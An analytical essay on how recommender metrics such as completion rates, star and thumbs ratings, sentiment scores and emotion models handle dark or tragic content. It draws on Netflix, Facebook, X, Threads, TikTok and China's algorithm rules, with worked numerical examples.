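Streaming removes some of the pressure to watch a title. A Quickflix customer who left a documentary on the shelf was wasting one of her three disc places, whereas ignoring a title on a streaming watchlist wastes nothing. People may therefore postpone titles more often now than they did in 2006.

In 2019 Netflix told a British House of Lords committee that it counts a household as a "starter" after two minutes of a film, a "watcher" after 70% and a "completer" after 90%. It later based its public figures on two minutes of viewing, which it considered long enough to show that the choice was deliberate. Since 2023 Netflix has divided total hours viewed by running time in its published charts.

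These measures can rank the same two viewings differently. Someone who stops *Schindler's List* after two hours has seen 62% of its 195 minutes and does not count as a watcher, while someone who watches 81 minutes of a 90-minute comedy counts as a completer. The first viewing ranks higher by total minutes, 120 to 81, but the comedy ranks higher when minutes are divided by running time, 0.90 to 0.62. Both viewings count equally under the two-minute rule.

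A viewer who stops a film partway may be bored, or may find it so upsetting that they save the rest for the next evening. If they do finish it, a measure that totals a month of viewing will count the film as completed, while one that looks at single sessions will record two partial viewings. People probably split long and painful works this way most often.

A recommender that treats leaving in the first few minutes as a sign of dislike will also favour films that are rewarding from the start. A slow film may spend half an hour on a family's ordinary life so that its destruction matters later, and a viewer who leaves after ten minutes has seen only the ordinary life. But viewers also leave bad films early, so a service can't ignore early exits entirely.

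Completion rates can also be misleadingly high for a grim film, because people who start a documentary about a massacre usually know what it is, and those who would hate it stay away. Suppose 200 people start one on purpose and 150 finish, a completion rate of 75%. The service then promotes it on the home page, where 1,000 more people start it and 300 of them finish. The overall rate falls to 37.5%, although three times as many people have now finished the film. A service that ranked titles by completion rate would stop promoting the documentary at this point, while one that ranked them by number of completions would keep promoting it.

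It is harder to establish whether these measures cause difficult works to lose exposure or get cancelled. Press articles often attribute the end of a Netflix series to its completion rate, and some cite outside analysts' estimates of a threshold at about half the people who started. Netflix executives have said more generally that they weigh a series' audience against its cost. Netflix might cancel a bleak series because viewers found it too painful to finish, but it might equally do so because they found it dull or because it was expensive to make.

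To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare bleak and cheerful series that cost about the same and that about as many people started watching. If the bleak ones ended sooner even though people who finished them valued them just as highly, that would be evidence that the measure was at fault. Netflix's recommendation experiment can't settle the question of exposure either, because it didn't sort titles by how dark they were.

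### Why Netflix replaced stars with thumbs

Ratings should help with some of this, because a viewer who took three evenings to finish a film can still give it five stars. Netflix used star ratings for years, then replaced them in 2017 with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Todd Yellin, then its vice-president of product, told reporters that a test of thumbs had brought in 200% more ratings than stars. He also said subscribers would give a documentary five stars and a silly film three, but watch the silly films more often. By then, Netflix treated what people watched as more informative than how they rated it.

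The Quickflix data are consistent with his observation. After accounting for genre and other features, the researchers found no clear relationship between a film's average subscriber rating and how long customers kept the disc, which suggests that high ratings did not lead people to watch a film sooner.

The star ratings may still have been accurate. Laibson's viewer, who watches a comedy every evening, could truthfully say that *Schindler's List* was worth more to him. People may also need several light evenings for every evening they are ready for a film about genocide, in which case the number of viewings is a poor measure of the value of each. Or subscribers may have given documentaries five stars because it seemed the proper thing to do. Yellin's comparison is consistent with all three explanations, but only the last is a reason to distrust the ratings.

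The change gave Netflix many more ratings but made each one less informative. A subscriber who would have given the documentary five stars and the comedy three may well give both a thumbs up, which hides the preference for the documentary. Netflix restored part of this distinction in 2022 by adding a double thumbs up for titles people loved.

### What an average rating leaves out

Star ratings also have weaknesses, some of which favour dark films. The first is that people mostly rate what they have chosen to see. Imagine a service with 1,000 subscribers, 100 of whom watch a grim drama and give it 4.5 stars on average. The other 900 would have given it an average of 2.5, so its rating would drop to 2.7 if everyone watched it. On the same service, 600 subscribers watch a comedy and give it an average of 3.8, and the other 400 would have given it 3.2. Its rating would drop only to about 3.6.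 The drama looks much better than the comedy because the people who would have disliked it didn't watch it.

The 4.5 rating is a good prediction for somebody who resembles the 100 viewers. It becomes misleading when the service uses it to recommend the drama to the other 900, who then leave after ten minutes and lower its completion rate.

An average also conceals disagreement. Suppose 100 people rate each of two films:

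- A harrowing film gets 60 fives and 40 ones, an average of (300 + 40) / 100 = 3.4.
- A mild film gets 40 fours and 60 threes, an average of (160 + 180) / 100 = 3.4.

The averages are identical, although the harrowing film delighted most of its audience and appalled the rest, while nobody loved or hated the mild one. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings are spread, is 1.96 for the harrowing film and 0.49 for the mild one. Converting ratings of three or more to a thumbs up would favour the mild film, giving it 100% approval and the harrowing one 60%. A service that predicts each subscriber's rating separately can avoid the problem if it has enough data to tell who belongs to which group. Most people on public rating sites see only the average.

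Finally, a star rating doesn't tell the viewer whether to report enjoyment or appreciation. We can use Oliver and Bartsch's averages to estimate how much this matters. Their serious films scored 5.80 for enjoyment and 6.53 for appreciation, and their light films 6.45 and 4.64. If people base a share *w* of their rating on appreciation and the rest on enjoyment, the serious films come out ahead when

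$$5.80+0.73w \;>\; 6.45-1.81w$$

which is true whenever *w* is above about 0.26. Serious films therefore win as long as appreciation makes up more than roughly a quarter of the rating. With a question such as "Did you have fun?", they would lose. The students had rated serious films they liked, so the threshold for serious films in general is probably higher.

### Revenue and ratings for films that end badly

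*The Data Science of Hollywood* (Del Vecchio, Kharlamov and colleagues, 2018), a study of 6,174 films, makes it possible to compare what people paid to see with what they thought of it. The researchers collected English subtitles for the films and used software to score each word −1, 0 or 1 for negative, neutral or positive. The software then smoothed the totals into a curve from the beginning of each film to the end. The researchers sorted the curves into six groups, using names from an earlier study of novels. Three of the six end with a fall: "Riches to Rags", which falls throughout, "Icarus", which rises and then falls, and "Oedipus", which falls, rises and falls again.

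| Emotional arc | Average US revenue ($ million) | Median US revenue ($ million) | IMDb users (out of 10) | Critics (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags (fall) | 29.9 | 7.8 | 6.52 | 57.6 |
| Icarus (rise, fall) | 30.6 | 7.9 | 6.54 | 56.3 |
| Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) | 31.4 | 9.1 | 6.52 | 56.2 |
| Rags to Riches (rise) | 29.7 | 8.6 | 6.64 | 57.1 |
| Man in a Hole (fall, rise) | 37.5 | 13.5 | 6.45 | 55.4 |
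| Cinderella (rise, fall, rise) | 33.6 | 10.8 | 6.51 | 56.4 |

Films whose sentiment falls throughout earned about $3.5 million less on average than other films. Del Vecchio and colleagues mark this difference as significant at the 5% level in their main results but only at the 10% level in their appendix. The appendix appears to be right, because the estimate is 1.94 times its standard error, just below the 1.96 usually required for the 5% level. Users of the film website IMDb rated these films within 0.002 points of the others, and critics rated them 1.5 points higher out of 100.

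The table only partly fits the pattern Yellin described, in which people avoid sad films but don't rate them any lower. Films that rise throughout had the lowest average revenue of all and the highest user ratings, so a happy direction did not sell tickets either. "Man in a Hole" films, in which things get worse and then better, clearly did best commercially. They earned $6.6 million more than the rest, so audiences in this sample evidently paid to see misery when it was followed by recovery. These films got slightly lower ratings from both users and critics but attracted more ratings and reviews, from which Del Vecchio and colleagues conclude that they were the most talked about but not the best liked.

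The researchers suggest that people can tolerate a long decline in a novel, which they read over many days, but don't want one packed into a two-hour film. In support, they note that "Icarus" and "Oedipus" stories were among the most downloaded in the study of novels. But they also cite a study of short films on Vimeo, typically about eight minutes long, in which an arc that ended in a steep decline attracted the most comments. That result would be surprising if compressed declines put people off, although comments don't measure ticket sales.

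Budgets may matter as well. Among the 215 films that cost over $100 million, those with arcs that fell throughout earned about $48 million more than the others. The researchers suggest this may explain the success of films like *The Last Samurai*. However, they ran 48 tests, comparing six arcs in eight budget ranges, and found three results significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three.

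A falling curve is also an imperfect sign of a tragic film. The researchers grouped films by how the tone of the dialogue changes, so a film that is equally bleak from start to finish could have a flat curve. They also included only films with box-office figures, so they could learn nothing about grim films that were never shown in cinemas.

### Do ratings favour dark works?

On this evidence, ratings do not generally penalize dark films. IMDb users gave films with falling arcs much the same scores as other films, and critics liked one of the three groups slightly better. *Schindler's List* has long been among the ten highest-rated films on the site. A service that sorted its catalogue by average rating would put it near the top, which suggests that not every common metric suppresses painful art. People who don't want to watch dark films tend to skip them, which should, if anything, raise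 the films' ratings. Del Vecchio and colleagues mention that people may be more likely to leave a rating after a bad experience, which would lower ratings, but this could affect comedies too.

Famous films are a poor guide to how obscure ones fare, though. According to the Washington Times, people in the film-choice experiment knew *Schindler's List* was great because all their friends said so. A new film on a similar subject has no such reputation to overcome people's reluctance, so it will collect fewer ratings.

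Having few ratings can cost it a high position even if those ratings are excellent. Sites that rank by rating often pull a score towards the overall average when few people have voted, because a handful of votes may come from the director's friends. Suppose a site treats every film as if it had an extra 1,000 ratings of 6.5 out of 10. A grim film with 200 ratings averaging 9.0 would then score

$$\frac{200\times 9.0+1000\times 6.5}{1200}\approx 6.9$$

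while a comedy with 20,000 ratings averaging 7.5 would score about 7.45. The adjustment is sensible, but it means that the reluctance which kept people from watching the grim film also lowers its place in the ratings.

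## How do sentiment measures misread dark works?

Before a grim new film has ratings, a recommender could rely on a sentiment score computed from its plot summary, subtitles or first review. But a score can be negative for several reasons, most of which are poor grounds for ranking a film lower.

### Four things a score can describe

Reviewing *Pearl Harbor*, the 2001 film about Japan's attack on an American naval base, a member of the consumer website Epinions wrote: "During this period I had a sick feeling, knowing what was coming". Sentiment software could be trying to score any of four things here:

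- The events depicted: bombs are about to kill people who suspect nothing.
- The author's feeling: how the filmmakers felt about the attack, which the reviewer doesn't mention.
- The viewer's feeling: the reviewer felt sick.
- The viewer's verdict: the reviewer gave the film five stars out of five.

The events and the viewer's feelings are very negative, but the verdict is the best the site allowed. With a photograph of a friend's new baby, the event, the parents' feelings, the viewer's feelings and the verdict all tend to be positive. Software that confuses these four things will therefore do well on cheerful material but badly on tragedies.

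In sentiment analysis, the author is whoever wrote the text being analyzed. The author of a film review is a viewer of the film, so a program that detects the author's feelings in a review is measuring a viewer's feelings about the film. On Facebook, the author is the person who wrote the post.

### Film reviews and car reviews

The *Pearl Harbor* review was one of 410 that Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), used to test a program for telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The program picked out pairs of neighbouring words that included an adjective or adverb, such as "sick feeling". It then used the search engine AltaVista to count the web pages on which each pair appeared within ten words of "excellent", and those on which it appeared within ten words of "poor". From these counts it calculated a score:

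$$\text{score}=\log\frac{\text{hits(phrase near "excellent")}\times\text{hits("poor")}}{\text{hits(phrase near "poor")}\times\text{hits("excellent")}}$$

The separate counts for "poor" and "excellent" correct for one word being more common than the other. A phrase scores above zero if it tends to appear near "excellent" and below zero if near "poor". Turney chose these words because five-star scales often define one star as "poor" and five stars as "excellent", so he was trying to measure the reviewer's verdict. The program classed a review as favourable if the average score of its phrases was above zero.

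| Subject | Reviews | Accuracy | Correlation with star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 75 | 84.0% | 0.46 |
| Banks | 120 | 80.0% | 0.62 |
| Travel destinations | 95 | 70.5% | 0.42 |
| Films | 120 | 65.8% | 0.36 |

Half of the film reviews were favourable, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The program misclassified 26 of the 60 favourable reviews, but only 15 of the 60 unfavourable ones.

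One of the misclassified reviews gave *The Matrix* five stars. The reviewer loved a character's slow speech, which made him seem "even more evil". The phrase "more evil" scored −4.384, meaning it appeared near "poor" about 80 times as often as near "excellent", after correcting for how common those two words are. "Sick feeling", in the *Pearl Harbor* review, scored −8.308. But a few extreme phrases may not explain the errors. If that review contained 39 phrases, the average for reviews of the film, deleting "sick feeling" would raise its score only from −0.38 to −0.17, which is still unfavourable.

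Turney suspected that good films often contain violence and death, and that descriptions of these scenes lower the scores of favourable reviews. If that were the whole problem, adding a fixed amount to every film review's score should have improved accuracy, but it did not when he tried it. Unfavourable reviews often mention pleasant things too. A three-star review of *Pearl Harbor*, which its author had marked as not recommended, got a slightly positive score. One of its positive phrases was "blue skies", from a description of Japanese warplanes swooping down on children playing baseball.

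Turney's explanation is that reviewers discuss the elements of a film, such as its events and characters, as well as the film as a whole. A car with good parts is usually a good car, but a film with an evil character is not necessarily a bad film. A word can also be criticism in one field and praise in another. *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, a 2003 follow-up, repeats Turney's example of "unpredictable", which is bad in steering but can be good in a plot.

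The film reviews covered only *The Matrix* and *Pearl Harbor*, both violent, so we can't tell whether the program would have done better on a gentle romance. Accuracy also varied within a subject, from 64% for reviews of Cancun to 81% for reviews of Puerto Vallarta, another Mexican beach resort, so the difference between elements and wholes is unlikely to be the only cause.

Newer software should make fewer of these mistakes. The follow-up predicted that programs trained on reviews with known verdicts would outperform Turney's, which had no such training. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reports that language models have since become much better at using context to work out what reviewers prefer. A program trained on enough reviews can learn that people who feel sick during a war film may still admire it. But this only works on texts that contain a verdict,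 and plot summaries usually don't.

### Emotion profiles from plot summaries

In *Text-Based Emotion Aware Recommender*, Leung, Griva and Kennedy (2020) wanted to recommend films by emotion but could not find a set of films labelled by emotion. They had already built a program that classified the emotions in tweets, so they ran it on 452,102 plot summaries from an online film database. For each film, the program estimated the proportions of seven categories: neutral, happiness, sadness, hate, anger, disgust and surprise. The researchers say they followed a standard list of six basic emotions that includes fear, but their published data have a column for hate and none for fear, so a horror film could not be scored as frightening.

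The tweet classifier had learned to recognize authors' feelings, since someone who tweets furiously is usually furious. But plot summaries mostly describe events. Someone who writes in a film catalogue that a farmer hunts down the men who killed his family is merely summarizing the plot. Leung and colleagues then averaged the profiles of all the films a user had watched and treated the result as the user's own emotion profile, even though it mostly reflected events in the films.

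The test user had watched 43 films. His largest category was hate, at 20%, and his smallest was happiness, at 9%. Adventure stories generally need enemies, so these figures don't show that he was hateful or looked for hatred in films. Scores also depend heavily on how a summary is worded. The classifier rated the original *Star Wars*, in which the villains blow up an inhabited planet, as 30% neutral, 26% happy and less than 2% angry.

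Leung and colleagues asked their system for 20 films with emotion profiles like that of *Indiana Jones and the Last Crusade*, which the user had seen. The list included *Anna Karenina*, a tragedy that ends in suicide; *A Night at the Opera*, a Marx Brothers farce; and *Ted*, a comedy about a foul-mouthed teddy bear. They found the results intriguing and thought the method might produce welcome surprises. They also said they had judged the lists by intuition and could not vouch for the accuracy of the emotion labels, though they thought the classifier had done a fair job.

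Averaging the emotions in a viewer's films would distort recommendations even if every film were labelled perfectly. Suppose a viewer alternates between tragedies that are 90% sad and 10% happy and comedies that are 10% sad and 90% happy. Her average profile is half sad and half happy. Leung and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how well a film matched a user, with a score of 1 when the two profiles have the same proportions. A bittersweet film that is half sad and half happy would score 1 for this viewer, while the tragedies and comedies she actually watches would score only 0.78. The system would therefore recommend bittersweet films, which she has never chosen, ahead of the kinds she has.

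### Do readers share an author's sadness?

People who post on social media often write about their own feelings, so a sentiment score has a better chance of capturing what the author feels. It doesn't measure whether readers come to feel the same way.

Facebook studied emotional contagion in an experiment that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. According to *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, the researchers altered the feeds of a sample of users so that some saw more positive emotion and others more negative. The results suggested that emotions can spread online without tone of voice or facial expressions. *Digital emotional regulation paradox* describes the effect as a measurable change in what users later posted, and notes that the experiment set off an intense debate about whether platforms should be allowed to manipulate emotions in this way.

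Because the researchers changed the feeds themselves, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of people who happened to see different posts. But what people post is an imperfect record of their mood. Someone who reads about a friend's bereavement may decide not to post a joke because it would be tactless, without feeling any sadder. Counting emotional words makes such cases harder to detect. "So sorry for your loss" is kind but contains two gloomy words, and "not happy" contains a cheerful one. In a large enough sample, a change can also be measurable but too small for any user to notice.

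Facebook users can attach a feeling to a post, such as "feeling sad". In a later, more direct study at Facebook, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues compared these feelings with the responses that paid labellers expected readers to have.

| Author's feeling | Expected response of readers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | Saddened | 0.50 |
| Worried | Scared | 0.36 |
| Sad | Touched | 0.25 |
| Excited | Excited | 0.12 |
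| Grateful | Grateful | 0.11 |

An author's sadness predicted readers' responses better than excitement or gratitude did, but even a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Some sad posts touched readers, and a score of the author's mood would record only the sadness. Similarly, in the Twitter study, scoring only the text would have overstated the effect on readers. But the labellers were imagining other people's responses, so the table may partly reflect their belief that sad posts make people sad.

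### Facebook's model of readers' responses

Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues made this comparison while building a system to predict how Facebook users would respond to posts. They ruled out detecting the author's emotional state, partly because they considered it ethically questionable and partly because their purpose was to suit the reader. They settled on 15 possible responses. Five are especially relevant to dark posts:

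| Response | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Saddened | The reader feels grief or unhappiness |
| Scared | The reader feels fear, worry or stress |
| Touched | The post moves the reader |
| Constructively angered | The post is angering but informative, valuable or good for society |
| Destructively angered | The post is unproductive, unhealthy or close to breaking the rules |

The other ten were adoring, connected, entertained, excited, grateful, informed, inspired, neutral, relaxed and surprised.

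The researchers divided anger in two because people can benefit from venting together about a shared problem, whereas spam and abuse make people angry without any such benefit. They might still want to show a user the first kind of post, but probably not the second. The two labels therefore record a judgment about whether the anger is useful, as well as the feeling itself. Sadness and fear were not divided this way, so a careful report on a famine and a gory still from a video could both be labelled "saddened". Labellers could choose up to three responses, though, and might add "informed" or "touched" to the report.

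In all, 348 people labelled nearly 820,000 English posts, with five people judging each one. The posts contained text and images but no video. The labellers answered the question "How might someone feel after seeing the following post?" The researchers had decided not to ask how the labellers themselves felt. The labellers weren't the users whose feeds Facebook wanted to rank, and five people were too few to average out personal differences.

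Each labeller's judgements had an average correlation of 0.52 with those of the others. The figure was only 0.28 in an earlier study of authors' emotions, although that study used 28 categories and three labellers. Agreement was among the lowest for the two kinds of anger, so it seems hard to judge from outside whether someone's anger is worthwhile. Sadness might be just as hard to judge.

The researchers also developed software that collected 4 million labels from comments. If several people wrote things like "This is so cute" under a post, the software labelled the post "adoring". When the researchers checked 6,000 posts, at least two of three human labellers agreed with all of the software's labels 90% of the time. This method uses what readers actually wrote, but it misses everyone who read a post and didn't comment.

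### Why Facebook left sadness out of the training data

The labels described how people in general would respond, but Facebook needed predictions for individuals. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues therefore assumed that if labellers called a post inspiring and a user had clicked "like" or "love" on it, that user had probably felt inspired.

They didn't think this worked for negative responses. Someone who "likes" a post about a miscarriage of justice may be angry about it, or may just be supporting the person who wrote it. They therefore kept the "touched" label but withheld the labels for sadness, fear and both kinds of anger, and left personalizing those to future work.

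The model still learned something about sad posts, because it was also trained to predict whether users would click each reaction, including "sad" and "angry", or would hide or report a post. But the sad reaction can mean either sympathy or dislike, which was one reason the researchers hired labellers. When they dropped the "saddened" labels, they kept this ambiguous reaction but lost information that might have clarified it. The sad reaction matched those labels only loosely, with a correlation of 0.36. The support reaction also correlated most strongly with "saddened", at 0.14, apparently because people use it to respond to sad news.

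This ambiguity makes it hard to decide how many points a sad reaction should add to a post's score. Suppose two posts each receive 100 sad reactions. The first is a friend's announcement that her father has died, and 95 of the people who react are glad they saw it and offer sympathy, while 5 wish they hadn't seen it. The second is a page's photograph of a fatal accident, which 30 are glad they saw and 70 wish they hadn't. If a welcome view counts as +1 and an unwelcome one as −1, the announcement is worth 90 and the photograph −40. The average across all 200 reactions is 0.25, and using that as the weight of a sad reaction gives each post 25 points. Any other single weight would also give the two posts equal scores.

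A negative weight would lower the photograph's score, but it would also hide news of the death of a friend's father from people who wanted to know. Subtracting points for predicted angry reactions, as Meta does, carries a similar risk when the anger is constructive. Because the reactions are identical, the system needs information about the post and the user to tell such cases apart.

### Using emotion without ranking by it

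Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues considered using the emotion model by itself to rank posts, but decided against it because an emotional response alone doesn't necessarily indicate whether a post should move up or down. This is probably the paper's most important decision for dark content, because a system that ranked by predicted emotion would need a fixed rule about whether sadness is good or bad.

The model summarizes each post as a list of 32 numbers. A second model uses this list, along with other information, to predict how a user would answer a survey question about her preferences for the post. This second model could in principle learn that one person wants sad posts from her friends and another wants fewer sad posts of any kind. But it may not do this well for dark posts, because the first model was trained without the labels for sadness.

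The researchers tested the idea on about 1.5 million survey answers. They measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Adding the emotion information closed more than 8% of the gap between the old model's result and a perfect one. For example, if the old model had ordered 75% of these pairs correctly, closing 8% of the gap would raise that to 77%. The emotion information was the most important input to the survey model.

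Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues then ran a 14-day experiment with more than 20 million users. Views of misinformation, engagement bait and other content that broke Facebook's rules fell by more than 0.6%, and the number of likes rose by about 0.4%. They take this as a sign that people choose higher-quality content when they have more control over what they see. The fall in rule-breaking content gives this some support. The rise in likes is weaker evidence, because a feed that replaced sad posts with cheerful ones would probably also get more likes, whether or not the sad posts were worth reading. The published results don't show whether users saw more or fewer posts that were sad, frightening or moving.

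The system also predicts the response to each post separately, and Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues say it isn't clear how these responses combine over a session. This is a serious gap for doom content, because the system could predict the same emotion for the fourth hour of earthquake coverage as for the first.

### Should a recommender match a low mood or lift it?

Other researchers want recommenders to respond to how the user already feels. Hasan and Bunescu reviewed 207 papers on recommenders that use emotional information. They sorted these systems using the psychologist Klaus Scherer's distinction between attitudes (stable judgements, such as liking a film), emotions (brief reactions to something specific) and moods (longer-lasting states without a clear object). By this distinction, a viewer's verdict is an attitude and the sick feeling during *Pearl Harbor* is an emotion.

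They complain that researchers often confuse these. One study they criticize used the word "sentiment" for awe, anger, fear and sadness, which are emotions. The mistake does little damage when feelings and verdicts agree. They cite a study of airline reviews in which anger and disgust made people less likely to recommend the airline, as one would expect, since people don't fly to feel angry or disgusted. The systems they review for inferring attitudes from text mostly cover products, restaurants and travel, though some cover films and books.

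Hasan and Bunescu's survey contains two conflicting ideas about what to recommend to a sad user. Its general description of these systems says the software favours items that match the user's current state, which would mean sad songs for sad people. Elsewhere, the survey suggests amusing content during moments of sadness. Many of Taruffi and Koelsch's listeners liked sad music when they were sad, so amusing content may not suit them, even if it sounds kinder. Matching the user's mood, however, could keep someone low for longer. The music service Deezer avoids guessing by letting listeners pick a mood.

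An educational system in the survey gives students harder material when their mood is positive and easier material when it is negative. That may be good teaching. But a film service that did the same would offer difficult films only to cheerful people, even though someone who has just lost a parent might want a serious film about grief.

### A system that tries to end low moods

Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, propose a recommender that steps in when a low mood persists. On ordinary days it recommends the video that the user is most likely to watch. After three or more consecutive days of mostly negative or neutral emotion, it hands control to a program that learns by trial and error which recommendations earn the highest reward:

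$$R=R_{\text{engagement}}+\alpha R_{\text{emotion}}+\beta R_{\text{cause}}$$

The first term rewards behaviour such as watch time. The second adds a fixed bonus when the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The third rewards improvements in features, including watch time, that a statistical analysis linked to the next day's emotion. The weights α and β scale the last two terms.

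There is a reasonable case for such a system, since an ordinary recommender may respond to someone's bad week by offering more gloomy material. But Jain and colleagues infer emotions from behaviour, so their measure of well-being is largely a measure of engagement. They count frequent interaction and steady viewing as happiness, a lot of scrolling with little watching as stress, and passive use as disappointment. So the woman who watches crash clips for an hour could count as happy if she also comments on them, and the man who scrolls past the Holocaust film looking for something lighter could count as stressed.

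Jain and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 simulated users and 1,000 simulated videos over 30 days. They report that it cut the average number of days users spent in negative states from 5.22 to 2.14, while engagement fell by 2.25%. This is hard to reconcile with a second comparison in the paper, in which users had 14.98 negative days with the full system and 15.45 without the emotion bonus. The program that classified users' emotions was 98.3% accurate, but the researchers had derived the correct answers from the same kind of behavioural data that it used to predict them. These results don't show that the system would make real people feel better.

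The simulated videos lasted 10 to 90 seconds, but we can work out how the reward would treat a tragedy someone had chosen. Suppose a woman decides to watch a four-part drama about a genocide, one part each evening, and closes the app afterwards without liking or sharing anything. The system classes her as disappointed three days running and takes over before the final part. Assume engagement runs from 0 to 1 and the bonus is worth 1, and leave out the third term. If the final part would hold her attention almost completely but leave her sad, it scores 0.9. A funny clip that half interests her and cheers her up scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Even with full engagement, the final part could not outscore a clip that cheered her up.

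The reward doesn't include her opinion of the drama. She could consider it the best thing she had seen all year, and the system would gain nothing by having shown it to her. A lasting impression would even lower the reward, because the program discounts future rewards by 5% for each day of delay. If the drama left her subdued for a week, the bonus for her recovery would be worth about 0.70 instead of 1.

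She could still search for the final part, since the system changes only its recommendations. Jain and colleagues recognize the risk of manipulating people's emotions and say any real deployment would need consent, transparency and user controls. With such a control, she could tell the system that she chose to watch something sad, which it can't reliably infer from her scrolling.

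## What gets suppressed when a platform aims for a positive feed?

Jain and colleagues tried to lift the mood of simulated users. Several real platforms have also set out to make their feeds more positive, and the Chinese government requires it by law. X's owner complained of negativity, Threads avoided politics and hard news, TikTok tried to break up runs of sad videos, and China's internet regulator targeted pessimism. In their announcements, they explained little about how software would recognize the unwanted material, so much of the evidence about side effects comes from journalists and outside tests.

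### X and "unregretted user-seconds"

On 4 January 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced a change to its algorithm to promote more informative and entertaining posts. In his announcement, which Social Media Today reproduces, he wrote that the goal was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds" and that too much negativity was increasing the time people spent on X but not the time they didn't regret. A week earlier he had asked users for more "positive, beautiful or informative" posts, according to MediaPost's *Musk Pushes Positive, Entertaining Content In X Algorithm 'Tweak'*.

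Unregretted time is a sensible target. It is close to YouTube's "valued watch time", and it would penalize the hour of crash clips. But Musk's post treats regret and negativity as the same thing. Suppose a woman spends an hour on X as follows.

| | Minutes she regrets | Minutes she doesn't regret |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts | 15 | 10 |
| Other posts | 20 | 15 |

She spends 25 minutes on posts she doesn't regret reading. If X replaced all the negative posts with more non-negative ones, and she regretted those as often as she does now, that would rise only to 25.7 minutes. She would lose the ten minutes of grim reading she valued, and she would regret more than half of the replacements, such as arguments about celebrities. If X replaced only the negative posts she regrets, the total would be 31.4 minutes. Filtering by tone would work much better for someone who regretted nearly every negative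 post she read, but X would have to ask people about regret to know how common that is.

Musk did not mention asking them. TechNave noted that X had not said how it would label content as negative. Social Media Today pointed out that Musk had spent two years posting about the ills of modern life, often more than 50 times a day, so a filter applied evenly might have caught many of his own posts. The studies of Twitter and X described earlier used data from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show whether the feed changed after the announcement.

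### Hard news on Threads

Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, opened in July 2023. Within days Adam Mosseri, who runs Threads and Instagram, said Threads would do nothing to encourage politics and hard news, though people could still post about them. The Washington Examiner's *Instagram CEO* quotes him as saying that any extra engagement or revenue was not worth the "scrutiny, negativity (let's be honest), or integrity risks". Some of these are problems for users, but scrutiny is mainly a problem for Meta. In early 2024, Threads and Instagram went further and stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow, unless the user changed the setting.

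This rule was about subject matter, so it would cover a cheerful post about an election but not a cruel one about a neighbour. It also limited discovery, so someone who had never heard of a war reporter was less likely to come across her posts, though her followers could still see them. As in the model of popular and niche items, the platform would then collect no evidence that this person might have wanted them.

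Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. Mosseri said that many people had made clear they wanted political content, and that it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around it (The Washington Times, 2025). The second reason is more important for dark content, because negativity lacks the parties, elections and office-holders that help a classifier identify politics. Different labellers might classify a father's account of losing his son in a shooting as political, negative, both or neither.

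Mosseri's explanation may be incomplete. Silicon UK's *Threads, Instagram To Promote More Political Content* describes the reversal as part of a shift towards the preferences of Donald Trump, who was about to take office. Meta also still wanted a positive tone. In a post quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said the company would bring back civic content while keeping its communities "friendly and positive".

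In the same round of announcements, Meta said it had removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been wrong. Daring Fireball complains that Meta gave no examples, so it is hard to know what the errors were. Meta made these removals under written rules, which give a moderator or a classifier much more guidance than a goal such as friendliness does.

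### Spacing out sad videos

In *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (16 December 2021), TikTok said it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. Such a video might be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". TikTok was also trying to detect feeds that broke no rules but had narrowed to subjects like loneliness or weight loss.

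A newspaper says its own test prompted the plan. Tom's Guide reports that the paper set up a bot to behave like a user with depressive tendencies, and that after 36 minutes, 93% of the videos it was shown were about sadness or depression. A depressed teenager who lingers on sad videos might behave almost as consistently as the bot, though few people would.

Of the aims described here, this one fits doom content best because it acts on the fourth hour of earthquake coverage but not on a single film about grief. No score for individual items can do that. The effect would depend on the rule. TikTok already avoided showing two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. If it treated sadness the same way, up to 50 in 100 videos could still be sad, compared with the bot's 93. A limit of one in five would reduce that to 20. TikTok did not publish a limit or explain how its software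 recognized a sad video.

The category would also include material that helps people. TikTok gives the example of a breakup video, which might make things worse for someone who has just ended a relationship. But break-ups were also one of the situations in which Taruffi and Koelsch's respondents listened to sad music, and some people probably want to hear from others who have been through one. Spacing these videos out is less drastic than hiding them, though a recently widowed man who wanted to spend an evening watching other widowers' stories would get them mixed in with unrelated videos.

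Later tests found that plenty of distressing material still reached new accounts. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* cites a December 2022 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which TikTok recommended suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within 8. These figures measure the time to the first such video, which a rule about clusters would not necessarily change. Another investigation it cites is more relevant because it measured how concentrated the content was. Within minutes, more than half of the videos in the test feeds concerned mental health struggles. According to Passionfruit, court documents reported by NPR also suggest that TikTok knew about "negative" filter bubbles, including one called "painhub". The problem evidently continued after the announcement, but none of this shows what the feeds would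 have looked like without the changes.

### "Positive energy" in China

Chinese law requires platforms to aim for a positive feed. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a phrase the rules do not define. Article 11 requires them to present information that conforms to "mainstream value orientations" in the most visible places, such as front pages, hot search terms and pop-up windows.

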